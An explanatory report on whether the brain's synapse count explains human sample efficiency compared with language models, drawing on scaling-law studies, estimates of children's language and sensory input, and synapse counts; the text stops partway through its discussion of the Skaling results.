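# Do larger neural networks learn more per sample, and does the brain's synapse count explain human sample efficiency?

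## What is claimed, and where the argument came from

Sample efficiency is a measure of how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People do far better on it than current artificial intelligence does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person meets about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the largest language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. (A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, on average somewhat less than a word.)

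One of several competing explanations for this gap is the size of the human brain. The brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another, while outside estimates put the largest AI models at perhaps five to ten trillion connections. Larger artificial networks usually learn more from each piece of text than smaller ones do, so perhaps people need little data mainly because their brains are so big. The main alternative to this size explanation is the algorithmic explanation, which holds that the brain learns by a better method.

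### Networks, loss and a worked example

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the strength of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results and passes on a number. These connection strengths make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text. Its parameters start out random. In each training step, the program runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the predictions with the actual next tokens, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. Backpropagation calculates this direction for all the parameters at once. Training repeats this step, often millions of times.

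Loss measures how poorly a network predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average, over the tokens in text held back from training, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct next token, and is measured in nats. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one sixteenth the loss would be 2.77.

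Sample efficiency can be measured as the number of tokens a network needs to reach a given loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on data sets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For two networks, one with 100 million parameters and one with a billion, the formula gives the following.

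| Loss to reach | Tokens needed, 100 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters | Token saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.79 | 10 billion | about 1 billion | nearly 10-fold |
| 2.96 | 1 billion | about 0.53 billion | just under 2-fold |

These are predictions of the fitted formula, not separate measurements, but both networks are within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. The token saving is the factor by which the larger network can cut its data and still match the smaller one.

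The saving is much bigger in the top row because the small network there already has plenty of text and is limited by its size. More text would barely help it, so a bigger network can reach the same loss on a tenth of the data. In the bottom row, the small network is short of both text and parameters, and extra parameters can only partly make up for the lack of text. The amount of data saved by a tenfold increase in size therefore depends on the starting point, which is central to much of the later dispute.

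The larger network saves text but not computation, since each token takes about ten times as much arithmetic. That is partly why AI companies, which had plenty of text until recently, had little reason to build networks far too big for their data. The token counts include only distinct text. A network may go over its data set several times (each complete pass is an epoch), and Kaplan and colleagues ended each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

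### The argument in four premises

The size explanation needs four things to be true:

1. A larger network reaches a given loss on fewer tokens than a smaller one.
2. A synapse does about the work of a parameter, so the brain is a far larger network than any current model.
3. The saving continues as networks grow to the size of the brain.
4. At that size, the saving is large enough to cover the gap between people and models.

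If all four hold, nobody needs a superior learning algorithm to account for how little data people use.

The claim that larger networks need fewer tokens is the best supported. Kaplan and colleagues found this across the full range of sizes they tested. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls it one of the most universal observations in the field, saying that a larger model's loss falls more steeply with the amount of data processed, whatever the task. The evidence comes from language experiments that vary size and data separately, similar work on images and games, and theories of why extra parameters should help.

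Counting one synapse as one parameter is a convention that makes the arithmetic possible. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses this one-to-one rate as a probably conservative baseline, because a biological neuron may do more than an artificial one. Branwen raises a puzzle about higher rates. If each synapse is worth many parameters, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain, and he finds it hard to believe that GPT-3 knew that little. Either brains use their synapses wastefully or the assumed rate is too high. The evidence here consists of synapse counts and comparisons between animals with larger and smaller brains.

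Extending the saving to brain size requires a long extrapolation. A hundred trillion synapses is nearly 70,000 times the parameter count of the largest network in the 2020 experiments, though only ten or twenty times the estimates for today's largest models. Branwen asks how large a network must become before it stops gaining in sample efficiency, and why nobody has found out. Kaplan and colleagues themselves reported diminishing returns when size grows and data stays fixed, and a brain would have to differ from a language model in this way, with more connections relative to its data. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train oversized networks repeatedly on a small text, because these come closest to a person's situation.

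The argument's most vulnerable premise is that the reduction in data is big enough. Using the fitted laws, Patel calculates that even unlimited parameters would cut the data requirement of a well-balanced model only about tenfold, while he puts the gap at thousands to millions. If he is right, size can't fully explain the gap, even if the other premises are true. But his result relies on extrapolating one formula far beyond the data it was fitted to.

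The argument also relies on an assumption missing from the four premises, that loss is the right measure for comparing people with machines. Branwen notes that even GPT-2, a small language model by present standards, seems to predict the next token better than people do, while doing much worse than people at most practical tasks. So people become competent on less text than a language model needs, but they do not match its loss. Patel defines sample efficiency in terms of competence, as the data needed to work fluently in a given domain. The size explanation therefore has to assume that the effect of extra parameters on loss carries over to competence.

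If a brain-sized network trained by present methods could match people on the same data, size would be a sufficient explanation for human sample efficiency, but the brain might still be using something else.

### How the argument took shape

The comparison between the brain's number of synapses and a person's amount of experience owes a good deal to Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research. In a 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, *Deep learning is going to be able to do everything*, he compared the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which he called parameters, with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. He said people have a huge number of parameters for the amount of data they get. Neural networks cope surprisingly well with little data and many parameters, he said, "but people are even better". He expected progress to take both quite a few conceptual breakthroughs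 and a massive increase in scale.

He made the comparison more concrete in a conversation with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson, which AIhub published as *What is AI?* (2022). He counted each fixation of the eyes as one training example. A person makes perhaps 10 billion fixations in a lifetime, which leaves about 10,000 synapses per example. Statisticians have traditionally advised against using more parameters than data, because the model can simply memorise the data. Hinton tried the brain's ratio anyway on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The network needed roughly half a billion parameters, and it worked. His explanation was that the network very quickly stops making errors on the training images, and with no errors left it stops learning before it can overfit.

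This is an anecdote about an easy task, and Hinton gave no accuracy figure. It suggests that a heavily overparameterised network (one with far more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly) can still learn properly. It does not show that the extra parameters reduced the number of images needed, as the size explanation requires.

In O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, Hinton also passed on a theory that neurons fire in noisy spikes because "we have many more parameters than we have data points". The noise would act as regularisation, meaning it would discourage the network from memorising. His views on the learning algorithm varied. He told Hanson that he was beginning to think the brain probably does not use backpropagation, and Branwen quotes him suggesting, in a remark about GPT-4, that the machine may have the better algorithm.

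The empirical half of the argument comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that larger models were more sample-efficient and expected the trend to continue. Over the next few years, writers on blogs and forums combined this result with the brain's synapse count. GPT-3 had trained on more tokens than it had parameters, while a person has tens of thousands of synapses for every second of life. This could mean that the brain is the same sort of learner as a language model, driven to an extreme size by a shortage of data, or that it follows a different scaling law in which data matters less.

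*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the brain is enormous because its data is scarce. An animal's lifespan limits how much data it can collect, whereas evolution could add synapses as long as the animal could supply the energy. Training such a large network on so little data uses computation very inefficiently but makes good use of limited experience. The post applies this argument to self-driving cars. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 billion parameters at low precision, which is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in a driver's brain. On this account, no amount of extra driving data can fully make up for the small size of a network that has to run on the car's computer.

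Even so, the post treats size as only one of several factors, and argues that together they seem adequate without a major undiscovered algorithm. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, a researcher whom the post criticises for expecting much better algorithms, conceded that the size story "hangs together" and called it popular among people who work on language models. But he thinks it is wrong because brains differ from giant language models in too many ways. For example, brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

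Patel raises the size explanation as an objection to his own view and answers it with the tenfold limit. A reader put that answer to the post's author and admitted to having tried and failed to refute it with rough estimates. Branwen takes a third position in an essay that treats 2024 as the present in places but also cites work from 2025. He agrees that the brain's size is what matters, but thinks an ordinary training run would waste that size, because a huge network would just memorise a small data set. In his view, the network would need unusually large parameter updates and heavy regularisation to learn general rules instead. He labels the proposal speculative, and it makes the size and algorithm explanations harder to separate, since a new training recipe is arguably a better algorithm.

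So it is easier to find critics of the view that size alone explains human sample efficiency than people who seriously hold it. The view is still worth testing, because explanations that combine size with other factors also depend on how much of the gap between humans and neural networks size can explain.

### The rival explanations

Four other accounts compete for the same gap.

- **A better learning rule:** the brain changes its synapses by a procedure that gets more out of each experience than backpropagation does.
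- **Planning with a learned model of the world:** the brain learns how its surroundings behave and then practises in imagination, so that a few real events can do the work of many.
- **Priors from evolution:** people are born with structure and drives that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and so have less left to learn.
- **Richer data:** a child's words arrive together with sight, sound and touch, and the child can choose what to explore, so a bare count of words understates what the child has to learn from.

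## How much data people and models learn from, and how many synapses a brain has

### Words heard and read

Patel's estimate of 200 million tokens by adulthood assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words per waking hour. Recordings suggest that small children hear about half that. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) analyzed 3,213 day-long recordings from 329 Denver-area families, made with small recorders worn by children aged 2 to 48 months. Software counted an average of about 12,600 adult words spoken near the child in a 12-hour day, and this hardly changed with age after the first few months. At that rate a child hears about 23 million words by age five and 60 million by thirteen. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, draws on the same research for its figure of less than 100 million words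 by age 13.

Other methods give different estimates. In the 1980s the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley sent observers into 42 homes for an hour a month, and the observers' presence may have made some parents talk more than usual. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) takes a figure of 30,000 words a day from their work, more than twice the Denver average. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) gives three estimates of how many words a child hears by age five: 15 to 55 million from Hart and Risley, 10 to 35 million from Gilkerson and colleagues, and 6 to 60 million from the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank.

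*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives the most useful range here because it extends to adults. Frank calculates that a child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, which makes 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week through adolescence could bring the total to 400 million. A child who hears very little talk may get only 100,000 words a month and, without much reading, about 30 million by age 20. Such a child can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

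The published training set sizes for recent language models range from about 12 to 40 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) 15.5 trillion, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. Meta's Llama 4 Scout used about 40 trillion. Small differences between these figures mean little because each developer splits text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens of text would become more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers tried. Patel's upper range, hundreds of trillions, is a guess about companies that keep their numbers secret.

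A person who read 250 words a minute for 80 years without stopping would finish about ten billion words, less than a thousandth of Motif 3's training set.

The published training sets are between about 30,000 times (12.5 trillion tokens against 400 million words) and about a million times (40 trillion against 30 million) as large as Frank's adult totals. But a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens also knows far more than any adult, including dozens of languages and most of the world's public code. Developers added that text because it was available and it helped, so the growth in training sets since 2020 doesn't mean that networks became worse learners. A fairer comparison would use the smallest amount of text on which a model can do what a person does, but nobody knows that amount. GPT-3, which could pick up simple new tasks from a few examples, trained on 500 billion tokens, over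 a thousand times a well-read adult's total, and still fell well short of an adult at most things. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts of text could produce only incoherent autocompletion and could not learn new tasks from a prompt. So, counting words alone, a thousandfold is about the smallest gap consistent with the evidence.

The gap also changes with age. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In the model, a child makes some progress toward learning a word each time they hear it, and an exponent, κ, sets how fast the odds that the child says the word grow with age. If κ is 1, every hearing adds the same amount, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. The fitted values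 ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

Frank then trained GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about a three-year-old's total, and applied a comparable estimate to each word. The exponents clustered around 1, whether he followed one network through training or trained separate networks on larger and larger samples. Children's learning accelerated much more, though some of that acceleration could come from maturing speech and memory, and parents report only what children say, which lags behind what they understand. A single figure for human sample efficiency therefore averages over a slow start and a very fast later phase. If size explains human sample efficiency, a larger network would have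 to speed up as it learns, in a way that these small ones did not.

### The other senses

Counting the words a child hears leaves out the sight, sound and touch that come with them. Yann LeCun argued in a 2024 lecture that a child takes in more data through vision alone than a language model gets from text. He multiplied two million optic-nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second each and by the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake. That gives about 1.15 petabytes, roughly 57 times the 20 terabytes in ten trillion tokens of text at two bytes each.

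LeCun's rate per fibre is probably about eight times too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured how much information guinea pig retinas send out while responding to natural kinds of motion. From this they estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or roughly 10 bits a second per fibre. The second eye adds perhaps a fifth more, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. Over the waking hours of the first 12 years, this comes to about 2,400 trillion bits, or 300 terabytes. A 40-trillion-token training set takes up 640 trillion bits on disk, or 160 trillion if we count only the unpredictable part of the text, at about four bits a token. The child's eyes therefore deliver 4 to 15 times as much data as the text, so humans have no advantage in sample efficiency when it is measured in raw bits.

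However, raw bit counts overstate how much information the eyes provide compared with text. The figure of four bits a token excludes what a reader could predict from the surrounding text. The retina also removes some redundancy, but only over short distances and fractions of a second. A child who sits in the same kitchen for an hour receives more than 40 billion bits from the retina, most of which repeat what the first few seconds already contained. Nobody has measured how many bits would remain after a good predictor removed the repetition, but the number could be smaller by a factor of ten or of ten thousand.

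Patel instead converts what the senses take in into tokens, as a model that processes images would, and gets tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A hundred billion is about 260 tokens per waking second. By this count, the gap shrinks from about a millionfold to a few hundredfold. Current models also train on images and video, which the published text counts exclude, and including them would widen the gap again.

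### What blind and deafblind people show

Blind people receive much less sensory data than sighted people but don't learn language and reasoning far more slowly, which is evidence that sensory data isn't what makes people efficient at learning them. Patel points out that blind people lack the faculties tied to sight but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are also fully intelligent. Byrnes extends the argument to deafblind people. He recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the sensory data that reaches the brain. If so, someone blind from birth grows up with less than a hundredth of the usual sensory data.

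This is the best evidence against counting every bit from the retina as training data, but it has limits. Estimates of vision's share of sensory data vary widely. By one rough estimate, hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position together carry about as much data as vision, so a blind child would lose only about half of the total. Blind children also handle objects, move through rooms and hear people talk about what they are doing, so they still get plenty of evidence that words refer to things. The argument rules out the sheer volume of visual data as the explanation for children's efficient language learning, but some physical experience, perhaps a fairly small amount, could still make language much easier to learn.

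Evidence from deafblind people would be more informative, but clear cases are rare. Helen Keller learned language through letters spelled into her hand and earned a university degree, but she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Many people who are deafblind from birth have other disabilities with the same cause, which makes slow development hard to interpret. Deaf children who get no sign language early in life often have lasting difficulty with grammar, so people apparently need language at the right age, even though they can do without most visual input.

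The size of the gap therefore depends on what counts as data.

| What counts as data | Person | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, for a well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 12.5 to 40 trillion tokens | 30,000- to 100,000-fold |
| Words, for a 20-year-old who heard and read little | 30 million | 12.5 to 40 trillion tokens | 400,000-fold to over a millionfold |
| All senses, converted to tokens | about 100 billion | 12.5 to 40 trillion tokens | 100- to 400-fold |
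| Raw bits from the retina to age 12 | 2,400 trillion bits | 160 to 640 trillion bits | none; the person receives 4 to 15 times more |

The gap that needs explaining is plausibly between a hundredfold and a millionfold. Evidence from blind people supports the upper half of that range, while the breadth of what models know is a reason to doubt the very top. The bottom row is hard to defend as a measure of useful data.

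### How anatomists count synapses

A synapse is too small to identify reliably under an ordinary light microscope, because the gap between the two cells is only about 20 millionths of a millimetre wide. Anatomists use electron microscopes, which can image only tiny samples, and then estimate the total from those samples. The standard method is stereology. They cut preserved tissue into very thin slices at systematically random positions and count the synapses in small boxes. To avoid counting a synapse twice, they include only those that appear in one slice and not in its neighbour. They then multiply the resulting density by the volume of the whole region to get a total.

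Pakkenberg and colleagues (2003) used this kind of method to estimate that the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about 150 trillion synapses. Most statements that the brain has 100 or 150 trillion synapses come from this estimate. It covers only the neocortex, but the rest of the brain adds fewer synapses than its neuron count suggests. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) dissolved the brains of four men into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei of neurons and counted them in samples. They found about 86 billion neurons per brain, with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells that receive only about four or five connections each, so the cerebellum has perhaps one or two trillion synapses.

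The least certain part of these totals is the number of synapses per cubic millimetre. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published the most detailed reconstruction of human cortex so far. The sample was about a cubic millimetre of temporal lobe, which surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy to reach the diseased area beneath it. Using electron microscopy and machine learning, the team found about 150 million synapses. An adult cortex has a volume of roughly 500,000 cubic millimetres, so this density would give about 75 trillion synapses, half of the 2003 figure.

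An older study by Peter Huttenlocher (1979) examined frontal cortex from people of all ages and found about 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre in adults, seven times the density in the Harvard-Google sample. Scaled up the same way, this would give about 550 trillion synapses for the whole cortex. The two studies looked at different parts of the cortex and used different stains, and their preparation methods shrink tissue by different amounts. A sensible range for the adult cortex is therefore 75 to 550 trillion, with 150 trillion as a middle value.

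Young children have more synapses than adults. Huttenlocher found that synapse density in the frontal cortex peaks at age one or two, about 50 percent above the adult level, and then falls until about age 16 as the brain removes connections. People therefore do a lot of learning while their number of synapses is shrinking. In Frank's data, word learning accelerates up to age three, and preschoolers who pick up a word from a few hearings are past the peak in synapses. The number of synapses alone therefore doesn't set the speed of learning within one life. This doesn't refute the size explanation, because the brain is far larger than any model at every age, and removing the least useful connections may be part of how it learns.

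### The size of current models

Developers publish the parameter counts of open models but mostly keep those of closed models secret. The last column of this table is the middle estimate of 150 trillion cortical synapses divided by each model's parameter count.

| Model | Parameters | Status of the figure | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | published | about 860 |
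| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1 trillion | published | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026) | 1.6 trillion | published | about 94 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | 2.8 trillion | published | about 54 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 1.8 trillion | unconfirmed estimate | about 83 |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, 2026) | 10 trillion | rumour | 15 |

Kimi K3, the largest model in this report with a published size, is the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its developer, Moonshot AI (Kimi, 2026). Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion, which would put the ratio of synapses to parameters at 30.

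Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active for any one token. The cortex has about 3,000 times as many synapses as the model has active parameters. But only a small fraction of the brain's neurons fire strongly at any moment, so comparing totals is fairer.

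### What one synapse is worth

The table assumes that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. One way to test this is to compare how much information each can store. Bartol and colleagues (2015) reconstructed a small block of rat hippocampus, which is important for memory, and looked for cases in which one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of the same receiving cell. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their size measured how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The two synapses in each pair were nearly the same size. Given the full range of sizes in the tissue, this precision allows about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits of information. Samavat and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method and found 24 distinguishable sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

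Artificial networks can work with about the same precision. DeepSeek trained its V4 models so that most of their parameters use only four bits each. In terms of storage, one synapse is therefore a good match for one parameter. The match is less exact during training, when programs normally keep parameters at much higher precision so that many tiny adjustments can add up. A synapse with 24 distinguishable sizes would need some other way to track such small changes. The synapse measurements also come from only one region of the rat brain, and they show how finely the brain can set a synapse, but not how much of that capacity holds useful information.

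A synapse could store more information than a parameter. The designer of an artificial network chooses which units connect, whereas growth and pruning determine the connections in a brain. Because growth and pruning depend partly on experience, the choice of partner can also store information. Picking one neuron out of 10,000 within reach takes about 13 bits, roughly three times as much information as the synapse's strength holds. If experience determined every such choice, each synapse would hold as much as four four-bit parameters. But genes and chance determine much of the wiring, so four is an upper limit for this effect.

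People also cite a study by Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) as evidence that real neurons are much more powerful than artificial ones. The researchers trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex would fire, given the signals arriving at its synapses. Accurate prediction required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, which make a branch respond disproportionately to several signals that arrive together, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Taken literally, this means that each cortical neuron is a deep network, and each synapse could be worth hundreds of parameters.

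There are several reasons not to read it that way. Nobody has measured how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial one, and that number may also be large. Imitating a physical object in full detail is also much harder than doing its job. Byrnes compares the neuron to a transistor, which takes a 22-parameter model to describe accurately, even though a digital circuit uses it only as an on/off switch. Imitating a whole network may also take less computation per neuron than imitating one neuron alone, because a large network can share work that separate imitations would have to repeat.

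A more basic objection to the size explanation is that most of the imitation network's parameters describe the physics of the cell, not what the animal learned. Those physics are much the same in every neuron of that type. If a larger network saves data, it does so because it has more adjustable connections to fit to experience, whereas fixed properties that all cells share are closer to a better architecture. So if the finding does show that neurons are powerful, it supports the algorithmic explanation at least as much as the size explanation.

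Other considerations make a synapse worth less than a parameter. Image-recognition networks usually apply the same small set of parameters at every position in the picture, so they need to learn to detect an edge only once. The visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field, and many of them must learn or inherit nearly the same thing. This repetition is greatest in the early visual areas, which hold only a few percent of the brain's synapses, so by itself it has little effect on the total. Signals in the brain are also noisy, and some synapses, though no one knows how many, may hardly change after they form.

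The comparison also depends on which synapses we count, because most of the cortex does not process language. On one rough count, Broca's area and Wernicke's area, the two classical language regions, take up three of the about fifty areas on the standard map of the cortex, or 6 percent. Six percent of 150 trillion synapses is 9 trillion, close to the rumoured number of parameters in the largest language model. That is probably too low, because understanding a sentence about cooking also uses knowledge of kitchens, which the brain stores elsewhere, while a language model has to store both that knowledge and the grammar in the same parameters. But counting the whole cortex gives too high a figure, since much of it moves the body and processes sight and sound in detail that no text model needs.

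These considerations give three estimates of how many parameters a brain is worth.

| Estimate | Assumption | Brain's parameter-equivalent | Compared with Kimi K3 | Compared with a 10-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Only the language areas count, or the lowest synapse count holds and about one synapse in eight does a parameter's work | about 10 trillion | 4 times | equal |
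| Middle | One parameter per synapse, 150 trillion synapses | 150 trillion | 54 times | 15 times |
| High | Ten parameters per synapse, for wiring and the complexity of neurons | 1,500 trillion | 540 times | 150 times |

The middle estimate has the best support, because it rests on direct counts and on storage measurements that roughly agree with the precision of artificial networks. The high estimate leads to the puzzle that Branwen raised, since it would make GPT-3 about a ten-thousandth the size of a brain. The low estimate nearly rules out the size explanation, because the largest current models would be about as big as the relevant part of the brain, yet they still need thousands of times as much text as a person does.

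Suppose that the brain is 54 times larger than Kimi K3, the middle estimate, and that size alone explains a 30,000-fold gap in data. Each tenfold increase in parameters would then have to cut the data needed about 400-fold. If the gap is only 100-fold, because sensory experience counts as data, each tenfold increase would have to cut the data needed about 14-fold. The more favourable of the two cases worked out from Kaplan and colleagues' formula gave a saving of nearly tenfold.

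## Experiments that vary model size and training data in language

Experiments on language models show how much text a tenfold larger network saves, at the sizes that researchers can afford to train.

Researchers usually train a separate network for each of many combinations of network size, N, and amount of training text, D, and record its loss. Comparing networks trained on the same text isolates the effect of size, and comparing networks of the same size isolates the effect of the amount of text. The researchers then fit a scaling law to all the losses together.

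### The first grids

Kaplan and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they trained networks with roughly a thousand to a billion parameters on the full 23 billion tokens of text, usually for 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or nearly six passes through the text. Loss fell faster in the larger networks. In the other, they trained networks on subsets of the text, the smallest about a thousandth of the whole.

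They write that "large models are more sample-efficient than small models", meaning that larger models reach a lower loss when trained on the same amount of data. Their formula predicts that after 10 billion tokens, a network with 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.79 and one with a billion parameters has a loss of 2.42.

The largest reduction in training text they reported was almost 100-fold, for a very large network compared with the smallest network that could reach the same loss. This comparison makes the large network look unusually efficient, because a network barely big enough to reach a given loss needs an enormous amount of text to do so, and almost any larger network needs far less.

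The formula they fitted to the grid is

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

L is the loss. The first term inside the brackets measures the shortage of parameters and shrinks as N grows, while the term with D measures the shortage of text. The exponent α_N is 0.076 and sets how fast the loss falls with size when text is unlimited, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent. The exponent α_D is 0.103 and sets how fast the loss falls with text when size is unlimited, so doubling the text lowers the loss by about 7 percent. N_c (6.4 × 10^13) and D_c (1.8 × 10^13) only set the scale, and they depend on how the researchers split text into tokens. These values come from fitting size and text together. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted each trend separately, they got an α_D of 0.095 and larger values of N_c and D_c, and people quote both sets.

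For a network of 100 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, the parameter term is about 19,200 and the text term is 1,800. A network ten times larger has a parameter term of about 3,500, so its text term can rise to about 17,500 before its loss matches the small network's. The larger network therefore needs only about a tenth of the text to reach the same loss.

The formula fitted very well except on the smallest subset, about 22 million tokens, where one epoch was only 40 training steps and the networks began to overfit early. An average child hears about that many words by age five, so the formula was least reliable at the amount of data closest to a young child's. Kaplan and colleagues also said they had not tried to improve regularisation, and that doing so might change their results.

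### An additive formula and its correction

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found a bias in how Kaplan and colleagues had handled short training runs. Training programs usually lower the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, towards the end of a run so that the network can settle. Kaplan and colleagues planned all their runs for the same length. Partway through a long run, a network hasn't yet had this final phase, so its loss is higher than if they had planned to stop there. This makes small amounts of text look less useful than they are. It probably also hides part of how much less text larger networks need, because larger networks reach a given loss earlier in a run.

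To find out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They matched each network's learning-rate schedule to the length of its training run. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, as long as training does not go beyond one epoch. They got nearly the same answer from three methods of analysis and from separate sets of web text and computer code.

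To test the recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter network, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computation as training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter network, on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. The result doesn't count against the size explanation, because Chinchilla also saw more than four times as much text. The experiment held computation fixed, but the comparison between brains and models depends on how size affects learning when data is fixed.

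Their formula is simpler than the earlier one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited size and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training. The exponents α and β set how fast the penalties shrink, and A and B set how large they are. In this formula the penalties are added together, so extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text there is.

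Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the institute Epoch AI showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the original constants were wrong. They recovered 245 of the runs by measuring the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, then repeated the fit. One clue to the error was the published uncertainty ranges, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print added to the error, changing the text penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

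| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected constants, training uses computation best at about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70. The correction also makes the penalty for limited text grow faster as text becomes scarce, so a larger network can save slightly less text.

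Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem. The parameter counts in the original paper differ by as much as 15.2 percent from those a standard formula gives for the same designs. Refitting with three versions of the counts did not meaningfully change the constants or the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

Larger errors in the parameter counts did change the fit. When Schaeffer and colleagues added up to about 40 million parameters to every network, or subtracted as many, the fitted α, the exponent for how much size helps, ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Errors like this can happen when one team counts the table that turns tokens into numbers and another leaves it out. The exponent is therefore sensitive to how parameters are counted, particularly for the smallest networks, while the recommended ratio at ordinary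 scales is fairly stable. All of these tests assumed the additive formula, so they can't show whether it has the right shape.

There was already a sign that the additive formula might not hold at the brain's ratio of text to size. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were strangely high, up to 70 percent above those of networks trained with similar computation, and they could not explain why. These runs had the least text for their size, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. A person with 150 trillion synapses who encounters 200 million tokens has about one token for every 750,000 synapses, so the formula broke down as the ratio moved toward the brain's.

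### When size and text are out of balance

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, directly tested the additive assumption on two grids of training runs. The first grid, which another team had published under the name Farseer, has 404 runs, with networks of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters trained on 1 to 512 billion tokens. The second is Meta's own set of 134 runs, with networks of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters trained on 316 million to 316 billion tokens.

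Videau and colleagues' most direct test doesn't depend on any formula for the loss. Around each run in the Farseer grid, they fitted a smooth surface to the neighbouring runs and estimated how quickly the loss falls as parameters increase, and how that rate changes as text increases. The second quantity, called the mixed derivative, would be zero everywhere if size and text acted independently, as the additive formula assumes. They found that it was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative.

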